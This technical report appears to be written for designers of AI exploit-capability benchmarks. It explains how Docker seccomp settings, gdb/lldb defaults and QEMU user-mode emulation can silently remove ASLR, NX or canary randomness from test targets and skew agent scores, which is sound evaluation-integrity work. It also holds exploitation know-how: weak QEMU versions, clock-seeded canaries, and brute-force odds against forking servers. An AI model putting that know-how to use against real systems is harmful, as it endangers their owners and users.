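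If a start-up script in a default container begins with "setarch -R", the command fails and the target never starts. This failure is obvious, so the risk comes from the workaround, as it does with the read-only error for randomize_va_space.

Debuggers are a common reason to remove the filter, because they try to turn off randomization for the programs they launch. In the forum thread *Running LLDB in a container*, the debugger lldb wouldn't run a user's program in Docker because it couldn't set the personality. Adding "--security-opt seccomp=unconfined", which removes the whole filter, fixed this. The user wanted another solution only because the automated build service didn't allow that option. gdb only prints a warning when the call fails, as in the Docker forum post *GDB breakpoints don't work, "Error disabling address space randomization"*.

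Docker also does not apply the default filter to privileged containers. A custom filter can have the same effect on randomization if it allows personality with any argument, which is an easy mistake when copying a list of system call names. Docker also applies no filter if it was built without seccomp support or the kernel lacks it.

Removing the filter leaves randomization on but lets programs in the container turn it off. Some, such as those that use Google's benchmark library, may already be trying to. Turning it off is harmless in a process that only times code, but if the process also launches the target, the target would inherit the flag.

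When version 1.27 came out in 2023, Kubernetes still ran containers with no seccomp filter by default. An option to apply the container software's own filter to every container on a node became stable in that release, but administrators had to enable it. An individual workload's configuration can also request the filter. Because the result depends on the Kubernetes version, the node and the workload, test designers should request the filter explicitly.

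This difference could change a result when a test moves from a laptop to a cluster. Suppose a launch script tries to fix the target's addresses for debugging by running "setarch -R ./target", and runs "./target" if that fails. On a laptop with Docker, the filter blocks the first command, so the target starts with randomization. On a Kubernetes cluster without the filter, the first command succeeds and the target starts at fixed addresses. The image, the program and the value of randomize_va_space are the same in both places, and neither run produces a failure that would make anyone investigate. The same AI agent could then score better on the cluster because fixed addresses make the target easier to exploit.

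### Flags set before the container starts

The filter restricts calls made inside the container but doesn't remove flags a process already has. So a container could also lose randomization if the process that launches it has ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE set.

The docker command sends a request to the Docker daemon, a background service that can even be on another machine, and a process on the daemon's side starts the container. Typing "setarch -R docker run" therefore sets the flag on the docker command but not on the container's programs. For the same reason, working in the kind of shell that GCC's wiki recommends doesn't set the flag in Docker containers started from it.

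Under the kernel's rules, a flag set on the daemon itself would pass to the software it launches and then to the container, unless some program on the way cleared it. On most machines the daemon starts at boot with no such flag. The riskier case is Docker inside Docker, where a test engineer runs a second daemon in a privileged container. Privileged containers run without the filter, so if the container's start-up script begins with a setarch wrapper, the wrapper works and the inner daemon starts with the flag. Every target that daemon launches might then have fixed addresses, even if each one has the default filter.

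Podman has no daemon, so its containers descend from the command that the user types. They could therefore inherit a personality flag set in the user's shell, unless Podman or the software beneath it resets the value. This is easy to test on a particular installation by starting a container from a shell with the flag set and checking the personality value of a process inside.

A harness can clear an inherited ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE flag by starting the target through a small launcher that first calls personality with 0, which Docker's default filter permits. This works whether the flag came from the daemon, a terminal or a wrapper further up the script, as long as no later command sets it again.

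## Debuggers that turn randomization off by default

On Linux, GDB turns off address randomization for every program it starts, by setting ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE, unless the user tells it not to. Kratochvil (2008) wrote the patch that added this behavior and made it the default. The patch's explanation, which is still in GDB's manual almost word for word, is that fixed addresses make runs easier to reproduce and let a programmer reuse an address from one debugging session in the next. Someone who finds a corrupted value can restart the program and watch the same address to see what corrupts it. With randomization on, the value would be somewhere else on the second run.

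Disabling randomization is a good default for fixing bugs, but it causes problems in exploit tests, where unpredictable addresses are part of what the agent has to overcome.

### What happens when gdb starts a program

The code is in a short file, linux-personality.c, which Machado (2024), in *Debugging with GDB and ASLR*, pointed out to another developer. In GDB's 2026 source, typing "run" has these effects:

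1. gdb calls personality with 0xffffffff to read its own flags.
2. If ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE is absent, gdb saves the old value and adds the flag.
3. gdb reads the value again and prints a warning if the flag is still missing.
4. gdb starts the program, normally through a shell, and the program inherits the flag.
5. gdb restores its own old value.

Because of the last step, commands the user later runs from gdb's prompt are unaffected. But the debugged program keeps the flag and its fixed addresses, even if gdb detaches.

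Cook (2010) started a program in gdb, suspended gdb and read the program's /proc/PID/personality file. The file contained 00040000, which means ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE was the only flag set. After Cook ran "set disable-randomization off" and started the program again, the file contained 00000000. VisualGDB's *set disable-randomization command* gives an example in which a stack variable has the same address on three runs in gdb, and three different addresses once the setting is off.

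The command is easy to misread because turning "disable-randomization" off normally leaves randomization on. It stops gdb from changing the personality flags, so the program will still have fixed addresses if gdb inherited ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE from a setarch wrapper or if randomize_va_space is 0.

gdb's developers have had to allow for this in their own tests. Kratochvil's patch included a test that started a program twice with the setting off and failed if a piece of heap memory had the same address both times. In GDB's current version, a match no longer counts as a failure. The test records "no randomization detected on this system" and stops.

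### Attaching, gdbserver and other tools

gdb can also attach to a program that is already running. The kernel has chosen the addresses by then, so attaching doesn't change them. In the comments under the 2010 post, Cook agreed that attaching gives a better view of a program's real environment than starting it in gdb. A harness can therefore attach gdb to a running target without removing its randomization. But if somebody then types "run" in that session, gdb starts a new copy, and this one has fixed addresses.

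gdbserver is a companion program that runs the target on one machine while the user works in gdb on another. Weigand (2011), in *Re: [rfc, gdbserver] Disable address space randomization*, proposed that it turn randomization off by default, as gdb did. One of gdb's own tests was failing on Ubuntu because it wrongly assumed that the stack would be in the same place on two runs. gdbserver now has this default and an option, --no-disable-randomization, to override it. The option was missing from gdbserver's help text until Alves (2015), in *Re: [PATCH 2/4] GDBServer*, added it.

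If the gdbserver command line names a program, gdbserver starts it immediately, and only gdbserver's own randomization option applies. Typing "set disable-randomization off" in gdb afterwards is too late, because the program already has its addresses. In "extended" mode, gdb can have gdbserver start programs later. GDB's protocol documentation describes a message, QDisableRandomization, that sends gdb's setting to gdbserver and applies to the programs it starts from then on.

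lldb, the debugger of the LLVM compiler project, also turns randomization off by default. Its setting is target.disable-aslr, and changing it to false solved the problem in the thread *Running LLDB in a container*, where lldb wouldn't launch a program under Docker's filter. The lldb developers then left randomization on in their own test suite. One of them argued that turning it off helps a person who debugs the same program repeatedly but adds almost nothing to automated tests.

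pwntools, a Python library that people use to write exploits in hacking competitions, has the opposite default. It leaves randomization on unless the script sets its aslr option to False. When it starts a program through gdbserver, it adds --no-disable-randomization itself. An agent that switches between pwntools and plain gdb could therefore see random addresses in one and fixed addresses in the other.

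| Tool | Randomization by default | How to keep it on | Under Docker's default filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| gdb, starting a program | Off | set disable-randomization off | Prints a warning and starts the program with randomization |
| gdb, attaching | Unchanged | Nothing needed | Unchanged |
| gdbserver | Off | --no-disable-randomization | Same as gdb, because they share the code |
| lldb | Off | settings set target.disable-aslr false | Doesn't start the program |
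| pwntools | On | Nothing needed | Unaffected by default |

### The warning in Docker

In an ordinary Docker container, the filter lets gdb read its own flags but not add ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE. gdb prints "Error disabling address space randomization: Operation not permitted" and starts the program anyway, with the same randomization it would have outside gdb.

This warning is good news for someone testing exploits, but it looks like a fault. The usual advice, as in the Docker forum thread *GDB breakpoints don't work, "Error disabling address space randomization"*, is to remove the filter, as the lldb user did. Durigan Junior (2020), in *[5/6] Document Linux-specific possible ptrace restrictions*, proposed putting similar advice in gdb's manual. The proposed text states that Docker users will probably have to disable the filter and gives a command for doing so, but it doesn't mention randomization.

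After that change, gdb can turn off randomization, so the warning disappears and every program that gdb starts has fixed addresses. Without the warning, the engineer has no reason to look further. The target's container may lose its filter too, which can easily happen when one configuration file describes both containers.

The advice had a practical reason, because Docker's filter can also block ptrace, the system call that a debugger uses to control another program, and gdb is of little use without it. But giving the container the SYS_PTRACE capability may be enough to allow ptrace while keeping the filter. The warning has a separate fix, "set disable-randomization off", which stops gdb from trying to change the flag. Unlike randomize_va_space, this setting can be part of an image, since gdb reads it from a start-up file.

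### The gdb that Docker built without the feature

Burgess (2018), in *Re: [PATCH] gdb*, describes how container permissions once affected gdb itself while a developer was compiling it. Burgess had sent the other gdb developers a patch meant to turn randomization off for one of gdb's tests. One reviewer noticed that the patch's command did the opposite because of a double negative. Another asked why anyone would need the patch, since gdb turns randomization off by default.

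The cause was a new set-up in which Burgess compiled gdb in one Docker container and tested it in others. Only the test containers ran with --privileged. Before compiling, gdb's build script checked for ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE support by trying to set it. Docker's filter blocked the call, so the script recorded the feature as unsupported and left out all the code for it. The finished gdb therefore never made the call in the test containers, where the call would have worked, and it printed no warning because the code for the warning was missing too.

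Alves (2021), in *[PATCH v2] Don't run personality syscall at configure time*, removed the check. Alves argued that the check tested the wrong machine, since most people use a gdb that their Linux distribution compiled elsewhere. He also named Docker's filter as one cause of the problem. The check was unnecessary too, because gdb could already handle a failed call at run time.

This accident left randomization on, so it didn't weaken anything, but upgrading gdb could. Suppose a harness runs its target in a gdb that was compiled in an ordinary container in 2019, and now runs in a container with no filter. The target's addresses are random. If an engineer replaces that gdb with one from after the 2021 change, the addresses become fixed, even though the target, the container options and the launch script haven't changed.

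### Stack addresses that move for another reason

A stack address found in gdb can be wrong outside it even if randomization is off in both places. Before a program starts, the kernel copies its arguments and environment variables to the top of its stack. The more space they take, the lower the rest of the stack sits. Wilson (2003), in *Stange gcc 3.3 bug on Linux/ia64*, used this to explain a compiler bug that seemed to depend on a single line in a build file. The line changed the size of the environment, which shifted the stack addresses of all local variables.

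gdb changes the environment too. Kratochvil (2013), in *[Bug-readline] readline modified env (LINES+COLUMNS)*, complained that readline, the library behind gdb's command prompt, sets two variables that hold the size of the terminal. In a window of 24 lines and 80 columns, "LINES=24" and "COLUMNS=80" take up 20 bytes, and a 64-bit program needs another 16 bytes for pointers to them. The kernel aligns the stack to multiples of 16, so local variables end up 32 or 48 bytes lower than they would without the two settings. The shell through which gdb starts the program can change the environment further if its start-up file sets variables.

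This matters most in tests where the designers turned randomization off on purpose. An agent might find a stack address in gdb, use it against the real target and miss by a few dozen bytes. Anyone reading the transcript could easily mistake the miss for a sign that randomization was on.

### A target that runs under the debugger

gdb's default can distort a test in two ways, depending on which copy of the program runs under it. If it is the target, success becomes too easy.

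A test designer who wants a record of where the target crashed might have the launch script start it in gdb, which can print the active functions after each crash. If gdb doesn't work properly in the container, the designer might remove the container's system-call filter to get the records. With the filter gone, gdb turns off address randomization by default. The target then has the same addresses every time it starts, so an agent that learns one can use it again after a restart.

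The designer could get the same record without this side effect by having Linux save a crashed target's memory to a file and then opening that file in gdb. Attaching gdb after the target has started would also work.

In CyberBinGym, a benchmark for exploiting compiled programs, a debugger doesn't seem to turn off randomization for the victim programs. Wijayadi and colleagues serve each one through socat, which connects the program's input and output to the network, and they don't mention a debugger in the program's container.

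### An agent that debugs a fixed-address copy

If only the agent's own copy of the program runs under gdb, the test understates the agent's ability instead of overstating it. The agent builds an exploit around an address it found in gdb. The exploit works there but fails against the real target, which has different addresses.

People run into this too. The *Robot Hacking Manual (RHM)* (2022) includes an exercise in which an exploit opens a shell when the vulnerable program runs in gdb but not when it runs directly from the command line. The manual attributes the difference to ASLR.

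It is less clear how often AI agents make this mistake, but they use gdb a lot. Across 100 CyberBinGym tasks each, Codex (running GPT-5.6) requested gdb 4,509 times, Kimi Code (running Kimi K3) 8,432 times and Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5) 922 times. Codex and Kimi requested gdb more than any of the other seven analysis tools that Wijayadi and colleagues compared. Claude more often used objdump, which reads the program file without running it.

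The totals come from searching the text of the agents' commands, so they don't show what gdb did each time. An agent can use gdb to read a program's instructions without starting it, or it can start the program several times in one session. More requests also didn't mean more success, since Kimi made the most and exploited nothing in the main experiment.

Frequent use doesn't prove that agents depend on the tool, either. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested agents that write inputs to trigger known bugs in the Linux kernel, and found that removing gdb hardly changed the results. The agents had mostly used gdb to confirm that an input reached the bug or affected the values they expected, and they rarely made substantial corrections afterward. But exploiting a bug often requires knowing exact addresses, which triggering one usually doesn't, so gdb's default could matter more in CyberBinGym than in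 those tests.

Much of what an agent learns in gdb is still true on a randomized target, where only absolute addresses change. In one CyberBinGym task, Codex used gdb to measure how far it could control a saved return address. The distance between a buffer and the return address after it is the same wherever the stack is.

Wijayadi and colleagues describe many failed attempts, but none was an exploit that worked in gdb and then failed because the victim's addresses were different. Most failures came earlier, when an agent had caused a crash but couldn't use it to take control of the program. This kind of failure was also less likely in the main experiment because its programs were apparently not PIE. Their own code would have been at the same address in gdb and on the victim, although the stack, heap and libraries could still have moved.

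Address mismatches are more likely in the follow-up experiment, which used 20 programs rebuilt as PIE and with other hardening. Codex failed on 18 of them. Wijayadi and colleagues attribute the drop partly to differences in how the agent searched and to failures in delivering exploits to the service, but they don't give a cause for every task, so address mismatches could explain some of the 18 failures.

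The agents' copies had fixed addresses in gdb only if their containers allowed gdb to set the flag. With Docker's default filter, gdb would have printed its warning and left randomization on, and there would have been no mismatch to mislead the agents. The paper describes the containers but not their filters. The researchers kept the agents' commands and the responses, so they could probably find out which happened by searching for the warning.

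Even if the mismatch occurs, an agent can recover by running its exploit on a copy outside gdb before attacking, or by noticing that the first attempt failed and trying again. The agent then loses mainly time and money, unless the harness limits the number of attempts. Whether this kind of failure is an error in the test is also debatable, because human attackers use the same debugger with the same default, and knowing about it is part of the skill the test is meant to measure. However, the comparison between agents becomes unfair if one agent's container has the filter and another's doesn't, because only the first would practice on a copy with random addresses like the target's.

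## QEMU user-mode emulation: fixed addresses, executable data and predictable canaries

gdb changes one flag and leaves the rest of the start-up to the kernel. QEMU's user-mode emulation takes over the kernel's part. It runs a single program built for another type of processor by translating its instructions and, as QEMU's manual describes, its system calls. It also loads the program, so QEMU decides where the program's memory goes, whether data can run as code, and which random bytes the stack canary comes from. Its developers built this mode to run and test software from other machines, and for many years it left out protections that an ordinary Linux kernel supplies. Some are still missing.

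### How a target ends up in the emulator

An evaluator can run programs under QEMU without invoking it explicitly. The programs in a container image are built for one processor family, such as amd64 (64-bit Intel-type processors) or arm64 (64-bit Arm), and a host with the other kind can't run them directly. Linux can handle this with a feature called binfmt_misc, which keeps a list of file patterns, each paired with a helper program. When a user runs a file that matches a pattern, the kernel starts the helper instead and passes it the file's name. Installing QEMU's user-mode package normally adds a pattern for each foreign processor, so foreign programs start with the same commands as native ones.

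Ordinary Docker containers share the host's list, just as they share randomize_va_space. Engineers often fill the list by running a privileged container that registers QEMU for many processors at once. Every image on the machine that was built for a different processor, including those from other projects, then runs under QEMU instead of failing with "exec format error".

Suppose a team moves its harness from amd64 servers to cheaper Arm ones. The target image exists only for amd64, and the configuration file names that platform explicitly, so Docker doesn't print its usual warning that the image and host don't match. The containers start and the target accepts connections. It runs more slowly than before, but the team could easily blame the cheaper servers.

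The kernel randomizes QEMU's addresses, sets the permissions of QEMU's stack and gives QEMU 16 random bytes, as it does for any program it starts. QEMU then loads the target with its own function, which has the same name as the kernel's, load_elf_binary. An engineer who inspects the host will find randomize_va_space at 2 and no ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE flag on the process, and checksec will list PIE, a canary and a non-executable stack. These results are correct, but they don't show which protections the target has while it runs.

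Some evaluators choose QEMU on purpose. Routers, cameras and similar devices mostly have Arm or MIPS processors, and user-mode emulation is the easiest way to run their software on a server. QEMU's *Emulation* lists 16 processor families that this mode supports. Even these evaluators may assume that QEMU protects a program as Linux would.

QEMU can also run a whole virtual machine, in which a complete Linux kernel loads the target. Docker Desktop for Linux uses QEMU this way by default, so a QEMU process on a host doesn't necessarily mean the target is running under user-mode emulation.

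### What runs amd64 containers on a Mac

Testers are likely to run into this problem by accident on a Mac, because current Macs have Arm processors and many test images exist only for amd64. Docker Desktop's settings determine which translator runs the target.

One possibility is Rosetta, Apple's translator for Intel-type programs. Docker made it generally available in Docker Desktop 4.25 and turned it on by default for macOS 14.1 and newer. Like QEMU, it starts through binfmt_misc, as a 2026 Docker release note about a start-up bug shows. Rosetta is a separate, closed-source program, so QEMU's code doesn't show how Rosetta places memory or enforces NX, and targets that run under it need their own checks.

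Turning Rosetta off is one way to end up with QEMU instead. In a GitHub discussion, a user reported that a program failed, apparently because Rosetta couldn't handle AVX, instructions that process several numbers at once. The suggested workaround was to disable Rosetta in the settings, which "should switch back to qemu". Like the advice to remove Docker's system-call filter, this fixes a visible failure but may also remove protections without any message.

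The choice of virtual machine software also matters, because Rosetta is available only with Apple's Virtualization framework, according to Docker's settings documentation. In *Docker VMM GA*, Hemmings (2026) announced on December 1, 2026 that Docker's own replacement, Docker VMM, was ready for general use and would gradually become the default for new installations, while existing users keep their current software. Docker VMM doesn't support Rosetta, and Docker's documentation from November 2026 warns that this makes amd64 emulation slow.

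That documentation doesn't name the emulator, but it is almost certainly QEMU. When Docker announced in 2025 that it would drop QEMU as a way to run the virtual machine on Macs, it added that QEMU would still emulate other processors. So QEMU's gaps may soon affect more Mac users. Two engineers with identical Macs, the same version of Docker Desktop and the same image could also get different translators because one of them installed Docker Desktop a month later.

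### Why the target's addresses stay the same

Henderson (2023) reworked how QEMU's user-mode code, in the `linux-user` folder, lays out memory, and the lines that the patches removed show the old starting addresses. Most 64-bit programs began at 0x4000000000, 64-bit Arm programs at 0x5500000000, and nearly all 32-bit programs at 0x40000000. QEMU searched upward from that address for free memory and recorded where the last block ended so that the next one could follow it, without using a random number at any step.

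A crash report in QEMU's bug tracker shows that QEMU loaded an amd64 PIE build of ldconfig, a standard Linux tool, at exactly 0x4000000000. QEMU reported the entry point as 0x4000009bc0, which is that address plus 0x9bc0, the offset the file lists for the first instruction. The addresses add up the same way in the tutorial where gdb had turned randomization off, but here nobody had used a debugger or changed a setting.

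The stack began only about 11 mebibytes above the program's code. On a real kernel, code and stack are in distant regions, each with its own random offset. QEMU had put the stack directly after the program's data, which left the heap no room to grow, so ldconfig crashed. The reporter wanted more space between the data and the stack and didn't mention that the addresses were predictable.

In a comment in the 2023 code, Henderson names the layout after ADDR_COMPAT_LAYOUT, the personality flag for Linux's older memory layout, and calls it "the only layout supported by QEMU". A target under QEMU therefore gets something close to what "setarch -RL" would give it on a real kernel. A launcher that calls personality with 0 can clear an inherited setarch flag, but it can't help here because QEMU's calculation never included the random offsets.

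Randomization on the host doesn't randomize the target's own addresses. The host kernel does move QEMU around in memory, as it would any ordinary program, but QEMU finds the real location of the target's memory by adding a number, guest_base, to each address that the target uses. In an older version of the code, QEMU computed guest_base as the address where the host had room minus the program's expected address. If the host's randomization moves the memory, guest_base changes by the same amount, and the target's own addresses stay the same.

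For a 32-bit Arm program, for example, QEMU 2.11 requested one block of nearly 4 gibibytes from the host, according to the QEMU bug report *static linux-user ARM emulation has several-second startup time*. Suppose the host puts this block at 0x7f1200000000 on one run and at 0x7f8800000000 on the next. A library that the target sees at 0x40000000 is then at host address 0x7f1240000000 on the first run and 0x7f8840000000 on the second. An attacker has to supply addresses as the target sees them, so the correct address is 0x40000000 on both runs.

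In the ldconfig report, guest_base was zero, so the target's addresses were the same as the host's. Host randomization still need not affect them, because Linux picks a random address only when a program doesn't request a specific one. QEMU requested specific addresses, and the kernel normally grants such requests if the space is free.

Some builds of QEMU load at the same address every time. According to the same report about Arm emulation, static builds of QEMU 2.11, which contain all the libraries they need, weren't position-independent executables (PIE). Static builds are popular for containers because they don't depend on any files in the image.

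### New constants in 2023 and host placement in 2024

Deller (2023) found "a whole bunch of memory layout issues" while working on user-mode emulation. The worst was a shortage of heap space, which matters to Linux distributions that compile packages for other processors under QEMU. As part of the fixes, which went into QEMU 8.1, Henderson replaced the old starting addresses with the defaults from each processor's Linux kernel and made QEMU load PIE programs far from their libraries, as Linux does.

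For an ordinary amd64 PIE program, the new formula gives 0x555555556000, which is 8 KiB above 0x555555554000, where Linux loads such a program when randomization is off. Henderson had copied the kernel's constants but not the random offsets that the kernel adds to them. For 32-bit Arm and x86 programs, the new constant is 0x400000. On Linux, an address like that is typical of non-PIE programs.

The change can mislead anyone who looks for the old addresses. The sample output in QEMU's manual still shows 64-bit Arm addresses just above 0x5500000000. An engineer who doesn't find that pattern might conclude that the target isn't emulated or that its addresses are now random.

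Fixed addresses can also hurt an agent. If the agent's workspace has QEMU 8.0 and the target runs under 8.1, addresses are fixed in both but at different values, so an exploit that works every time on the agent's copy would fail every time on the target. A workspace where gdb has turned off randomization has a similar effect, but here the repeated failures occur at the same address, which gives the agent a better chance of finding the cause.

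By 2024, when a program requested memory without specifying an address, newer versions of QEMU could let the host's kernel choose one. According to a bug report to QEMU, under certain conditions this placed the dynamic loader at address zero in the target's memory, which the musl C library mishandled, causing crashes. Henderson fixed this in *linux-user* for version 9.1 by leaving the address unspecified instead of turning the request into one for a particular address.

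As a side effect, the host's randomization can now affect a 64-bit target. QEMU lets the host choose where to put the target's libraries and stack, so their addresses may be random. But QEMU still requests the constant address for a PIE program's own code. An amd64 target on an Arm host would therefore usually have its code at 0x555555556000, even if its libraries moved from run to run. Knowing the code's address is often enough for an attacker who reuses the program's own instructions.

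QEMU only requests the constant address, and the host may be unable to provide it. For a 64-bit Arm program the formula gives 0xaaaaaaaab000, which is above the range that an x86-64 host normally offers to programs. The host's kernel then has to choose another address, so the code's address could still be random. The worst case is a 32-bit target on a 64-bit host. QEMU usually reserves the target's whole address range in advance and chooses the addresses within it, so all of them can repeat from run to run, even in current versions.

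Whether QEMU randomizes addresses can depend on its version, the target's processor and the host's processor, and the answer can differ between the program's code and its libraries. Testers can find out for a particular setup by starting the target several times and comparing the addresses of each part.

The highlights of QEMU 11.1.0, released on August 11, 2026, don't include address randomization for emulated programs (QEMU, 2026). The user-mode changes highlighted in UbuntuHandbook's *QEMU 11.1.0 Released with Recent ARM CPU Support & QMP Monitor Hot-Plug* (2026) concern a newer way of mounting file systems, processor information for three families and vDSO support. A short list could omit a small change, but randomizing every emulated program's addresses would be large enough that it would probably have been mentioned.

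### Data that ran as code until 2022

On a real machine, the processor enforces NX by checking the permissions the kernel has set for each page of memory. QEMU reads the target's instructions as data, translates them into equivalent instructions in a separate area of memory, and has the host's processor run the translations. The processor therefore checks whether the translations are executable, not whether the target's original pages are. NX works only if QEMU itself checks that a page is executable before translating anything from it.

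In 2019, Henderson reported in *linux-user does not check PROT_EXEC* that before running code from a page, QEMU checked only whether the page was readable, not whether it was executable. Nearly all of a program's data is readable, so NX had no practical effect on an emulated target. Henderson attached a small test that should have shown the problem on any processor, and had confirmed it for amd64 and 64-bit Arm.

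Before September 2022, QEMU recorded every target's stack as readable and writable but not executable. An engineer who listed the target's memory would have seen a non-executable stack, even though code on it would have run. Inspecting the memory map is better than inspecting the file in most cases in this report, but here it would have led to the same wrong conclusion.

Henderson later added to the bug report that the fix would also require changes to signal trampolines, short pieces of code that return a program to its normal work after it has handled a signal, such as a timer going off. QEMU used to write them on the target's stack, so enforcing NX without moving them would have crashed correct programs. The report's final status is "Expired" because nobody acted on it there, but the problem was fixed separately.

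In *accel/tcg*, Henderson made QEMU check for execute permission and described the function that should have been doing so as "a no-op". The patch was one of 20 in a series from September 1, 2022, aimed at version 7.2. Another made QEMU discard old translations when a program changed its memory permissions, since QEMU could otherwise have kept running them. Others made the translator stop at the end of a page for three processor families, because the next page might have different permissions. Another moved some code in QEMU's own tests to an executable part of the file, presumably because the test had been running it as data.

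In the same series, Henderson (2022) made QEMU's *linux-user* mode follow the PT_GNU_STACK header. If the header is missing, the stack is executable for 32-bit x86, 32-bit Arm, 32-bit PowerPC, MIPS and LoongArch programs, and non-executable for the rest. This rule is close to Linux's but can be stricter, because it makes only the stack executable. An old 32-bit x86 or Arm program without the header could therefore have a non-executable heap under QEMU 7.2 and an executable one on a real kernel.

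So emulation doesn't always make a target easier to exploit. But the stricter rule applies only to old 32-bit files, while the missing check affected every target before QEMU 7.2. The missing check is also more serious for a test, because it allows the simple attack that NX exists to stop. A test of whether agents can bypass NX would have counted that attack as a success even though NX wasn't enforced.

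An update to Docker Desktop can bring back an older QEMU. One release went back to QEMU 6.2.0, which lacks the execute check, so any target that QEMU ran on that release had no working NX. In Docker's *release notes*, the change appears as an ordinary compatibility fix for errors in emulated amd64 programs.

### Canaries that depended on the clock

QEMU has to give an emulated program the 16 random bytes, labelled AT_RANDOM, that the canary comes from, but at first it did not supply them.

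That fault was obvious because, as Alfonsi (2011) explained in *linux-user*, glibc's loader followed the missing label to an invalid address and crashed if it had been built with stack protection. The patch added the 16 bytes using rand(), a basic random-number function in C whose output depends entirely on a starting number called a seed. QEMU used the current time in whole seconds as the seed. According to a comment in the patch, the bytes weren't cryptographically secure "but it's not the aim of QEMU".

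On a real kernel, the 56 unpredictable bits of glibc's canary allow about 72 quadrillion values. Under this version of QEMU, the second in which the target started determined every byte of the canary. Someone who knew the hour in which the target started had at most 3,600 possible canaries to try, which is less than 12 bits. Two targets that started in the same second, on hosts with the same C library, had the same canary.

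An AI agent could learn the start time even more easily if it were tested on a target running under an old version of QEMU and could request a reset, because it would then know the start time to within a few seconds. A reset normally makes an attack harder by giving the target a new canary, but here it would help the attacker by revealing the start time. There is no sign that benchmarks such as ExploitGym used QEMU in this way.

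Reftel's 2014 patch, *linux-user*, let users choose the seed with the `-seed` command-line option or the `QEMU_RAND_SEED` environment variable. By default, QEMU still took the seed from the clock, though it now read the clock slightly earlier. Reusing a seed helps to repeat a run exactly, but it also produces the same canary at every start.

The environment variable is the riskier of the two. Programs pass their environment to the programs they start, and a Dockerfile can set an environment variable for every container made from an image. Unlike randomize_va_space, the setting is then stored in the image. An engineer might add QEMU_RAND_SEED while chasing an intermittent bug and forget about it. The variable does nothing on a processor that matches the image, because QEMU isn't used. If someone later runs the image on a different kind of processor, the kernel starts QEMU, which reads the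 variable, and every copy of the target gets the same canary.

Henderson's *linux-user* change replaced rand() with a better source of random numbers in May 2019, in time for QEMU 4.1. Since then, an emulated program's canary has been as unpredictable as a native one unless somebody sets the seed option, which still makes the random bytes repeat.

NX took much longer to fix than AT_RANDOM, probably because only the lack of AT_RANDOM broke ordinary programs. Software crashed without it, and users complained. A program that never tries to run its data works equally well with or without NX. Correct programs also hardly ever need address randomization. Emulator developers mostly hear about software that fails to run, so a missing protection that affects only attackers can go unnoticed or remain a low priority for years.

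### A patch written to add the missing protections

Some users have filled these gaps themselves. *Qemu aslr, heapaslr, pie, NX and W^X implementation* (Dliv3, 2019) is a copy of another developer's patch for QEMU 2.7.0, a version from 2016. The patch randomizes the addresses of the stack, the heap, the program's code and other memory. It can also enforce NX and W^X, the latter of which prevents memory from being both writable and executable.

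The patch shows that QEMU can support these protections, but its versions are weaker than their names suggest. Randomization is on by default, but NX requires an extra option that works only for Arm and MIPS programs. For any other processor, the code contains a condition that is never true, so a user could turn on NX for an amd64 target and get no protection and no error.

The stack gets one of 4,096 positions, or 12 bits of randomness, compared with about 30 bits on 64-bit Linux. For code, the calculation produces 32-bit addresses even for 64-bit programs. If several random positions in a row are unusable, QEMU goes back to its normal choice.

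The patch probably also improved the canary by accident. It reseeds rand() from the system's random-number device to choose addresses, and QEMU 2.7.0 took the canary's bytes from rand() afterwards. The canary would then no longer depend on the clock, and it would also no longer repeat for a user who had set a seed.

The patch is no longer needed for NX, because unmodified QEMU has checked permissions for all processors since version 7.2. QEMU still has no equivalent to the patch's address randomization. An evaluator who needs realistic randomization is better off running the target on a matching processor, or in a virtual machine whose own kernel loads it, than maintaining a patch for a 2016 version of QEMU.

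### Which version protects what

Linux distributions usually keep one version of QEMU for the life of a release and add only selected fixes, so old behavior lasts long after QEMU has fixed it. Ubuntu 22.04 is a common choice for servers, and Canonical supports it into 2027. It came with QEMU 6.2, which lacks the execute check and so leaves emulated targets without NX. Debian 12 has QEMU 7.2, the first version with the check, and Debian 13 has 10.0, so neither has this problem.

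The QEMU that runs the target may not come from the distribution, though. If an engineer registered QEMU through a privileged container, the version is the one in that container's image. In older setups, the kernel looks for QEMU among the container's own files, so the target's image needs its own copy, and updating the host doesn't update that copy. The entries under /proc/sys/fs/binfmt_misc show which QEMU binary the kernel will start, and running that binary with --version shows its version.

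The table assumes an unmodified QEMU and no seed. From 2014 onward, a seed makes the canary's bytes repeat in any version.

| QEMU version | Addresses in the target | NX | Source of the canary's bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 and earlier | Fixed | Not enforced | None, and programs using glibc could crash |
| 0.15 to 4.0 | Fixed | Not enforced | rand(), seeded from the clock |
| 4.1 to 7.1 | Fixed | Not enforced | A strong random source |
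| 7.2 and 8.0 | Fixed | Enforced | A strong random source |
| 8.1 and 8.2 | Mostly fixed, at new values | Enforced | A strong random source |
| 9.0 to 11.1 | Fixed for most 32-bit targets; for 64-bit ones, code usually fixed, stack and libraries may be random | Enforced | A strong random source |

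## Randomization that is on but weaker than it looks

When randomize_va_space is 2 and no personality flag is set, the kernel gives an ordinary target random addresses. The setting determines which parts of a program the kernel moves, but not how many positions it chooses from. On two hosts with the same setting, the C library of a 32-bit program could have 256 possible positions on one host and a single position on the other.

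### The chance of a lucky guess

With b bits of entropy, one guess at an address is right with probability 2^−b. If the target gets a new layout after each failed guess, the guesses are independent, and all k of them fail with probability (1 − 2^−b)^k. The chance that at least one is right is therefore:

1 − (1 − 2^−b)^k

At 8 bits, an attacker has an even chance of success after about 177 guesses. At 28 bits, it takes about 186 million.

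| Guesses | 8 bits | 19 bits | 28 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32% | 0.02% | 0.00004% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 0.2% | 0.0004% |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 17% | 0.04% |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | 85% | 0.4% |

The formula applies only when exactly one position is right, and sometimes several are. *The Illusion of Randomness* (Binosi, Barzasi and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on glibc's loader that filled up to 6 MB of memory with copies of the same text. Any guess that hit a suitable copy worked, so about one guess in 4,096 succeeded. At 300 guesses per second, a success takes about 14 seconds.

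### Servers that copy themselves

The guesses are independent only if the memory layout changes between them. It doesn't change when a server forks a child process for each connection, because every child inherits its parent's addresses and canary.

A wrong guess against such a server crashes only the child, so the attacker can cross off each position that fails. The chance of success after k different guesses is then k/2^b. On average the attacker needs about half as many guesses as against a program that starts afresh each time. (Copies of a virtual machine restored from one snapshot can share a layout too.)

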